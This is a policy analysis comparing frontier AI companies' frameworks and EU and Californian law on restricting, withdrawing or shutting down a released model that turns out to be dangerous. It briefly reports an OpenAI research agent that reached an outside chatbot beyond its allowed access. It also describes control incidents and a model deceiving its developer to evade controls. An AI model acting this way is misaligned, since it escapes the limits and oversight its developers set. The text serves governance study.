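Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still names several measures that limit a released model. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help beginners make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and access controls that exempt trusted users from the classifiers. Anthropic could respond to many discoveries by tightening these protections, but it no longer states what it will do if they are not enough.

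Anthropic's strongest remaining commitments, in Appendix A, are to delay development and deployment. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot match their precautions. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that would be easy to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

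These commitments would rarely help with a released model, because a company can delay only a deployment that has not happened yet. They could still apply if "deployment" includes continuing to offer a model after launch, but Anthropic does not say whether it does.

The term "highly capable" covers only models that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped to speed up AI progress dramatically, to roughly twice its usual pace. A chatbot that was mediocre at AI research would not qualify, even if its chemistry abilities were very dangerous.

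Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer in situations the appendix does not cover. This wording is broad enough to cover a released model. It dates from version 3.1 (April 2026), whose changes Anthropic described as mostly clarifications. Anthropic promises only to consider a pause, so it could keep the promise by discussing one and deciding against it.

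The Risk Reports offer a more promising route to restricting or withdrawing a model, because Anthropic must use them to weigh the benefits of its released models against their risks. If it relies partly on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous, it must also discuss the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models going. The company's leaders therefore have to consider the right question, which is whether the benefits justify the risks, but Anthropic does not say what happens to a model if they do not.

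### OpenAI: alternative conditions and a halt to development

OpenAI had a simpler rule in its first framework, a beta version published in December 2023. It scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in several risk areas, both before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. Limiting a model to trusted users was one possible way to lower the score.

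OpenAI presented this as a condition for release, but staff could easily have applied it to a released model. If new evidence had raised a chatbot's score from medium to high, the chatbot would clearly no longer have met the condition.

In version 2, OpenAI dropped the medium and low ratings. It also stopped rerunning its capability tests on models with the safeguards switched on, calling this a flawed way to check whether the safeguards worked. For a model at the High threshold, its Safety Advisory Group now judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is probably a better way to assess safeguards, since a model can refuse every question in a test and still be jailbroken, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a released model no longer meets the standard.

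If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or "potential alternative deployment conditions". OpenAI does not define this phrase, but an appendix of sample safeguards gives some idea of what it might include. For malicious users, the appendix lists blocking unsafe requests, checking identities, limiting how much each customer can use the model, and banning offenders, possibly permanently. For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, it lists limiting the model's access to the internet, tools and login credentials, or requiring a person to approve its actions.

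Most of the options O'Brien and colleagues identify have some counterpart in OpenAI's appendix, but shutdown does not. OpenAI stresses that the appendix is only illustrative, so the group could recommend something else, including withdrawal. OpenAI mentions rollback only in a passage on security, where it means reversing changes to its computer systems. It doesn't discuss replacing a released model with an earlier version.

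OpenAI's fast-track procedure is similarly open-ended and names no particular step. When a risk develops rapidly, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group should coordinate with the company's leadership on an "immediate reaction as needed", which could include turning a model off. OpenAI has also given lower priority to the safety drills in its first framework, preferring continuous attacks on its own systems. Anthropic has also dropped its exercises, so neither company now promises in its framework to rehearse an emergency withdrawal.

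The largest gap concerns models at the Critical threshold. In all three of its risk areas, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This implies that a model that has not yet launched would stay unreleased.

OpenAI does not say what should happen if customers are already using the model. If OpenAI learned that a released chatbot could run an entire novel cyberattack from a one-line request, the framework would require staff to stop developing the chatbot. Withdrawal is surely the better reading, since OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even when nobody outside the company can reach it. But employees would have to infer this, and someone worried about revenue could argue that the instruction covers only development.

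The omission may reflect how OpenAI chose the risks it tracks. A harm qualifies only if people feel it immediately or there is no feasible way to repair it. Withdrawing a model after such a harm would be too late, so it makes sense to concentrate on prevention. For the same reason, withdrawal is more valuable after an ability is discovered and before anyone is seen misusing it, but the framework neglects this period.

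OpenAI planned to cover Critical models in a later version of its 2025 framework, before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before that version was written, and OpenAI set out the stronger safeguards for it in a separate announcement. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its protections from training to release and included a section on incident response. Such documents can fill gaps in practice, but neither replaced the 2025 framework.

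### Google DeepMind: from a hold to a review before release

Early versions of Google DeepMind's framework explicitly mentioned stopping. Under version 1.0 (May 2024), if a model reached a warning threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold or take other steps to prevent an unprotected release. Under version 2.0 (February 2025), its response plan "may" involve a hold.

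Neither version clearly covered people who already had the model. "Further" deployment suggests new customers or new products, much like Anthropic's 2023 plan to stop adding customers. Such a hold would have limited how far the danger spread, but existing users would have kept the model.

Google DeepMind mostly names narrower measures for released models. The examples in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, included further safety training, monitoring, action against individual accounts, finding and patching jailbreaks, checking users' identities, and bug bounties. A company can tighten nearly all of these after release without interrupting service for ordinary customers.

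In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind relies mainly on its review before release, where a negative verdict puts the release on hold. Reviewers can also restrict a model already in use when its safety case is revised, but Google DeepMind does not specify which restriction would follow an unfavourable result.

The table compares the measures each framework names. It includes two superseded versions of Anthropic's policy because they were more specific about released models than the current version is.

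| Framework | Narrower measures named | What it provides if those are not enough | Stated preference among measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (superseded) | No new customers; minimum extra safeguards | De-deployment mentioned as rarely necessary; restricted access in extreme emergencies | Keep serving existing customers |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (superseded) | Blocked responses; weaker model in one field; more sensitive monitoring | De-deployment, replacement with a model below the threshold, later return | Least change to customers' experience |
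| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Classifiers; access controls for trusted users | Delays in certain competitive situations; a promise to "strongly consider" a pause | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Alternative deployment conditions"; stronger safeguards | A halt to development at the Critical threshold; nothing specific for released models | "As targeted and non-disruptive as possible" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Safeguards supported by a safety case | Another review, with no named restriction | Proportion to the severity of the risk |

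### The preference for the least disruptive measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said in writing that they prefer to disrupt customers as little as possible. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic said it would choose whichever interim measures "minimize changes to customer experience", but only "amongst options that satisfy the safety criteria".

OpenAI gives similar guidance to its Safety Advisory Group, which "will strive" to keep its recommendations narrow and to limit disruption "while still mitigating risks of severe harm". This guidance covers everything the group recommends when safeguards fall short, whereas Anthropic's footnote covered only temporary measures. It is also looser, because almost any filter mitigates a risk to some extent, while Anthropic required its interim measures to be as reliable as the full standard. OpenAI also requires safeguards to sufficiently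 minimise the risk. This stricter test appears just before the guidance, and both presumably apply.

Flynn and colleagues described Google DeepMind's framework as designed to address risks in proportion to their severity. Proportionality helps a company decide how much protection a risk calls for. When several measures would give enough protection, a preference for the least disruption helps it choose among them. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic said that its approach to risk should be proportional and also preferred the least disruptive measure.

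All of these principles are reasonable. A company that shut down a whole chatbot over a jailbreak it could block in an hour would harm many people for little gain, and it would probably be slower to act the next time. The principles are harder to apply when nobody knows whether a narrow measure will work. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to move on to de-deployment if interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests of the safeguards, but OpenAI does not say whether customers would keep the model during those tests.

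## Who can order a released model restricted or withdrawn

While a developer investigates a released model, someone has to decide whether customers can keep using it. Regulators have some powers over this decision, but it would normally start inside the company. All three companies have someone who must approve a release, which protects the public effectively before release because the model stays private until that person approves it. After release, the model keeps running until someone orders it restricted or withdrawn, so the right to withhold approval may no longer help. Who can give that order then matters more, as does who can step in if that person does nothing.

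### Anthropic: two people decide

Anthropic gives staff a formal channel for reporting possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish. An employee might use it, for example, after discovering that a released chatbot can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Staff can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must also have the option of reporting to a member of the Board of Directors. Anthropic promises to protect the employee from retaliation and to correct any breach it confirms. It updates the Board on these reports every quarter and must notify it promptly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk.

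This is mostly an improvement on version 2.2 of the policy, under which reports normally went to the officer alone. But the channel is for reporting breaches, and a model can turn out to be dangerous without anyone breaking a rule. Anthropic also promised, in a footnote to version 2.2, ways for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall risk from its models. Version 3.4 does not include that promise. The employee would no doubt tell a manager or the safety team anyway, but would be relying on the company's usual practices.

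Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. This authority is broad enough to include withdrawing a model. They decide after internal experts draft the report and colleagues, usually along with trusted outsiders, comment on it. The same two officials had the final say under version 2.2, which, unlike the current policy, explicitly provided for de-deployment.

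Anthropic does not say what happens if its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer disagree about withdrawing a model. Requiring both to approve a release lets either of them block it, but requiring both to approve a withdrawal would let either of them keep a dangerous model in use. The chief executive would presumably prevail, because the officer is a member of staff.

The officer's one power that could matter is interpreting the policy. If the officer ruled that "deployment" includes continuing to offer a model after launch, they could argue that the chatbot needed fresh approval to stay online, and then refuse it. This would take some courage, and nothing obliges the officer to read the policy that way.

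The policy also has no procedure for urgent decisions between Risk Reports. The chief executive could surely have the chatbot switched off at short notice, but would be relying on the general authority of the job, since the policy doesn't describe such an order.

### What Anthropic's Board and trust can do

The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management, usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. Anthropic promises to share the decision promptly with both bodies, along with the Risk Report and the internal feedback. Under version 2.2, the two executives had to share a decision to deploy "before moving forward", which gave the Board and the trust a chance to object in time.

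Anthropic's Board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose.

If Anthropic couldn't fix the nerve agent problem but kept the chatbot online because rival chatbots were just as dangerous, the next Risk Report would need approval from both bodies, and either could refuse. Anthropic doesn't say what happens to a released model if either body rejects the report, so it is unclear whether the company would have to withdraw the chatbot. One could argue that Anthropic may not go ahead without approval, and that keeping the chatbot online counts as going ahead. The two bodies might also have to wait months for the report.

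The rule also gives executives an incentive to rate the risk as low. They need the extra approvals only if they conclude that the risk from AI systems like Anthropic's is high across the industry and then justify going ahead partly by comparison with competitors. If they conclude that the risk is low, they can approve the report themselves, even though an optimistic assessment may be the one that most needs scrutiny.

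Since April 2026, the trust has been able to partly remedy this by requesting an external review of any Risk Report. It must approve the reviewers. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the Board and the trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. A very critical review would put pressure on the executives, especially if it was public, but they would still make the decision.

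Neither the Board nor the trust can order a withdrawal under the policy. The Board could probably get one anyway, since boards can normally instruct or replace a chief executive, but the trust would have to persuade someone else to act. The Board also cannot amend the policy on its own to give itself a clearer power, because the chief executive and the officer propose changes and the Board approves them after consulting the trust.

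### OpenAI: advisers who cannot block a decision

At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or how the company is carrying it out. OpenAI promises to investigate possible violations and take proportionate action on those it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

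The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. This person can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The chief executive can therefore withdraw a model in an emergency without waiting for the group to meet, but can also keep a model online before the group has given its view.

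The group's members also depend on the leaders they advise for their positions. OpenAI's leadership appoints them to renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who repeatedly recommended expensive restrictions might not get another term. However, OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, so there would probably be evidence if a chief executive ignored a warning.

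OpenAI's Board is a stronger check. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information from the leadership, and the Board itself may "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". If executives have left a released model available without making any recent decision to reverse, the Board could still mandate its withdrawal. OpenAI is the only one of the three companies whose framework expressly gives a body above management this power.

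OpenAI's Board must learn of a problem before it can act. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require anyone to alert it to an urgent discovery. Anthropic's policy gives its Board less power but a stronger right to be told about serious confirmed breaches.

### OpenAI's fast track

OpenAI's fast track is for cases such as a change in the company's understanding of a model's safety that calls for an urgent response. The June discovery fits that description well. On the fast track, the Safety Advisory Group urgently reviews the evidence while its chair works with the leadership on any immediate action needed.

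The chair's role is probably more important, because even a hurried review of test results could take days, and the chair can ask the chief executive to restrict the chatbot before the review is finished. But the chair cannot impose a restriction, even for a few hours. OpenAI does not say who may request the fast track or how quickly the group must finish.

A company could instead let the chair suspend a model for 48 hours, after which the chief executive would have to confirm or lift the suspension. The chief executive would keep the final say, but customers would lose access while the company was unsure. None of the three frameworks contains such a rule. The likely objection is that false alarms would be expensive, though a company could limit the power to the most severe risks.

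### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group needs people to produce the evidence it reviews. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper said this happened at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

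On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they differ on whether a team still exists. TNW reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI's previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July when the company merged safety work back into research.

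TNW raises two concerns about the change, that no single team now has a complete view and that the people who judge a model's risks work in the teams that ship it. It also gives the argument in favor, that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers may get more done. OpenAI's reply partly answers the first concern, since Jain oversees all three areas, but it does not show how independent the specialists are of colleagues who want to release a product.

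None of this changed who can withdraw a model, because the Preparedness team had no such power under the 2025 framework. But it may affect how quickly decision-makers learn of problems with a released model. A team dedicated to looking for catastrophic risks has a reason to keep testing a model after release, whereas specialists inside a product or research team might struggle to find time for last year's model when the next one is due.

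### Google DeepMind: an unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind added a one-paragraph section on governance to version 3.1 of its framework. In it, Google describes its governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says it has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels of the organisation. The section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems, but does not name any person, committee or board.

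Elsewhere in the document, Google says only that an "appropriate governance function" approves releases and reviews material updates to safety cases, and that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework. Either term could refer to senior committees with the power to shut down any product or to groups of middle managers.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes much of the new version but calls its governance section thin. It points out that Google does not explain who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that the framework now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind", as in earlier versions. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the laboratory or its parent company would decide to withdraw a model.

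Even if the problem discovered in June led to a material update to the safety case, Google says only that the governance function's review "might result in updates" to that case or the related risk assessment. It does not describe how the review could lead to an order restricting the chatbot. Google assesses its own adherence to the framework at least once a year, but it describes no channel for employees who think the company is breaking it.

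Outsiders cannot tell from Google's framework who should act if a dangerous model stays online. Google may have good internal procedures that it prefers not to publish, and a company of its size must have ways to take a faulty product offline. The only outside party it plans to inform is government. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities.

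The table shows who would do what at each company if a released model turned out to be dangerous.

| Role | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the alarm | Any employee, through a channel for policy breaches | Any employee, through the company's Raising Concerns Policy | Monitoring after release; no staff channel named |
| Advises | Internal experts; sometimes external reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
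| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Receives information | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Board's Safety and Security Committee | Government authorities, in some cases |
| Can overrule | Nobody expressly; Board and trust must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Board | Nobody named |

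### Emergency procedures and drills

Someone with the authority to withdraw a model also needs a way to do it quickly. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised emergency exercises covering pauses in training, security incidents involving a model's weights, and severe jailbreaks. It has since dropped that promise.

OpenAI gave its own safety drills a lower priority, calling continuous attacks on its safeguards a more durable approach. Such attacks are probably better for finding a weak filter, but they do not test how the organisation would respond. A drill could reveal that nobody can reach the chief executive at night, or that a cloud partner needs two days to switch a model off. Neither company appears to have publicly reported rehearsing the withdrawal of a released model.

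OpenAI's framework requires on-call staff around the clock to respond to security incidents once a model reaches the High threshold. Google DeepMind's framework lists a similar capability among the measures that might protect a model's weights from theft. Neither framework assigns such a team to dangers from a model's ordinary public use.

OpenAI has a more general procedure in the compliance document it published in May 2026. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which automated monitoring, employees or users can flag an incident. Response teams then assess its cause and scope and "take containment actions". This may allow lower-ranking staff to restrict a model before the leadership meets. But Blockport does not list the actions, and the Preparedness Framework still reserves final decisions for the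 chief executive or a delegate.

OpenAI described its current practice in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI splits a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee, which sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees them.

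For released models, 日本時事新聞 describes safeguards that block misuse as it happens and investigations afterwards. AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks or biological weapons work, and can combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI also reserves some of its strongest capabilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences for vetted experts. These measures make it easier to remove a dangerous user without affecting others, but they help less if the company has misjudged the model.

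OpenAI says it will investigate any safeguard failure, even if nobody has been harmed, and disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements over publication, but it can only make recommendations about withdrawing a model. Publicity might still push the leadership to act, though probably not within hours.

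### Stopping a training job and withdrawing a product

OpenAI has an emergency control for research jobs, called Control Room, that can stop models' output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research jobs also stop producing output.

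A company that hosts its own models could presumably build a similar switch for the public versions, since it also controls the servers that handle customers' requests. 日本時事新聞 mentions no such switch for released models. Deciding to use one would be harder than building it, because stopping a product could affect millions of users at once, while stopping a research job wastes computing time and delays a project.

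Developers can be slow to stop a model even when it is running internally. On 20 September 2026, a research agent at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. With a released model, more people would have a reason to object, so a decision to restrict or withdraw it could easily take longer.

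US government guidance has a similar emphasis. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for emergencies involving AI agents (it calls them "super intelligence" agents). It recommends that developers prepare their staff to respond, shut down unwanted activity, and verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

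Many of these steps would also suit a released model. But NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This definition would not cover a customer using a jailbreak to get instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot, because the chatbot would be doing what an attacker asked.

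## What the law and the companies' compliance documents add

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each signed a European code of practice that commits them to withdrawing a released model if necessary to keep its risks acceptable. None of their current voluntary frameworks includes this commitment. California law also requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Regulators can enforce some of these duties, whereas each company is mainly responsible for enforcing its own voluntary policy.

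### The European promise to withdraw a model

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must test their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is roughly one that could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale.

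The Act leaves the details open, so independent experts drafted a code that companies can sign. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the duties into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, but CSET notes that signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing and Meta had refused, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*.

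Under the code, a company may develop, offer or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the company must act, and can keep the model off the market, restrict it through licences or usage rules, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead.

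For AI systems, the AI Act defines a withdrawal as stopping a system from reaching more customers, and a recall as taking it back from those who have it or disabling it. A withdrawal would close the nerve agent chatbot to new customers, much as Anthropic planned in 2023, but only a recall would amount to full de-deployment, because it would also switch the chatbot off for existing customers.

This is the closest current equivalent to the clause Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Signatories must consider cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's rules also cover released models, because they include recalling a model that customers already have. Anthropic and OpenAI leave open whether their own rules about "deployment" still apply after launch.

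The code is less specific about the order of steps than Anthropic's old clause. The words "as necessary" leave the choice of measure to the company, which also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code limits that freedom a little, because the criteria must normally use measurable levels of capability and include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal a capability, and safeguards that someone circumvents.

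The promise also has a geographical limit, because the AI Act governs the European market. A company could block the chatbot in Europe and keep serving it in the United States, where it would be just as useful to someone planning a poisoning. The code would not prevent this, though the company would probably struggle to explain to its other customers why it accepted a risk there that it had called unacceptable in Europe.

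### How a discovery leads to a decision

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For the chatbot, one condition might be that somebody finds a reliable way past the filter on toxic chemicals.

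If one of the conditions comes true, or something else materially undermines the explanation, the company must carry out a full new risk assessment and update its report. Samwald and colleagues give other examples: the model gains new tools, people start using it differently, a similar model is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or an advance in testing suggests the original assessment was wrong. The last of these would cover a model whose ability was underestimated, a case that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly neglects.

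A jailbreak found in June could therefore lead to a withdrawal through a set procedure. The jailbreak would undermine the company's explanation, so the company would have to carry out a new assessment. If it then found the risk unacceptable, it would have to restrict, withdraw or recall the chatbot. None of the three voluntary frameworks currently connects all of these steps.

Under the code, the company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days to give it to the AI Office. The code sets no deadline for the withdrawal itself. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless a model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting are unchanged. That exception would often apply to an old chatbot that nobody has altered, which would then be re-examined only if someone noticed a problem.

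Outside researchers may be the first to notice a problem with a released model. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. A company that is reluctant to examine a profitable model closely therefore has less control over whether others examine it.

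Companies that refused to sign still have some of these duties. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, quotes Commission guidelines under which the AI Act itself requires continuous risk assessment and mitigation throughout a model's life. Further training after release counts as part of the same model's life, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by calling an update a new product.

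The code sets firmer deadlines for serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The signatory must state in its first report what it has done or intends to do. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

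These deadlines, the most precise in the law, would do little in the nerve agent case until somebody was hurt. If the company discovered the problem before anyone exploited it, it would have to reassess the chatbot but would not have a serious incident to report.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls among the Commission's powers. Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

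If executives at any of the three companies leave a dangerous model running, the European Commission can now overrule them for the European market. Among the voluntary frameworks, only OpenAI's gives anyone the power to overrule management. The possible fine is also large enough to matter, since 3% of $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion.

The Commission is less able to act quickly. It has to learn of the problem, often from the company's own reports, and may need to evaluate the model before it can justify a recall. It can also hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting any measure. If a jailbreak were spreading online, the company's staff would almost certainly have to act first.

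A company that signs the code can still breach the Act by handling a withdrawal badly. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could accept that a company had followed the code's procedures and still find that it had kept a model on the market that was too risky.

### California: follow what you publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that these developers must write, publish, carry out and comply with a framework for managing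 catastrophic risks.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*. It must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the risk assessment and any general restrictions on the model's use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the law forbids materially false statements about whether the company is following its framework.

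SB 53 does not require a company to withdraw a model, however dangerous it turns out to be. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that the law also does not require the company to be able to withdraw it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, critics had called this "kill switch" technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

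The objection is strong for models with downloadable weights but much weaker for hosted ones. California's lawmakers could have limited the requirement to hosted models, but SB 53 leaves it out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the new bill takes a "very light-touch approach".

SB 53 could still force a withdrawal indirectly. If a company's legal framework contained a clause like Anthropic's old one, the state could penalise the company for breaking it. But the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise about released models, so a company can leave such a clause out, or remove it later and publish its reasons.

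The penalties are small compared with the cost of a shutdown. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Even a company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. If it considered only money, it might prefer paying one fine to losing its main product for a day, although a lawsuit would also damage its reputation.

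The Attorney General would first have to find out about the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and official suspicion. The law does protect whistleblowers, which may help expose a neglected danger in a released model, since employees are likely to hear of it first.

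Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists four kinds. Three involve actual harm: death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

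Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model that deceives its developer could be reportable before anyone got hurt. The nerve agent jailbreak would not count as an incident until someone used it to cause harm, because the chatbot would be helping its user, not deceiving its developer. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets members of the public report incidents, but the state's public records law does not give others access to the reports.

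New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up similar to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended act relies mainly on published safety plans and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not appear to require developers to withdraw a released model.

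*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found the same pattern across American states, where the stricter proposals failed and the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The table compares European and Californian law on a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

| Question | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
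|---|---|---|
| What must the company do if the risk becomes unacceptable? | Signatories restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and reassess | Whatever its own published framework requires |
| Does a discovery without any harm trigger a duty? | Yes, a new assessment if it undermines the case for release | Only if the framework provides for one, or if the model deceptively evades controls |
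| How soon must it report an incident? | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Can an authority demand withdrawal? | Yes, the European Commission | The law names no such power |
| What is the maximum fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

### OpenAI's compliance document

The companies published fuller safety documents as the legal deadlines approached. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits and clear decision authority. This assessment seems about right for released models.

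OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the European Union. Under the framework, if the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that sufficiently reduce it. Although this wording suggests a rule for launches, OpenAI apparently expects the rule to matter later too, because the company lists monitoring after launch among the ways it finds out whether a model needs more protection. The framework does not mention withdrawing, recalling or rolling back a model.

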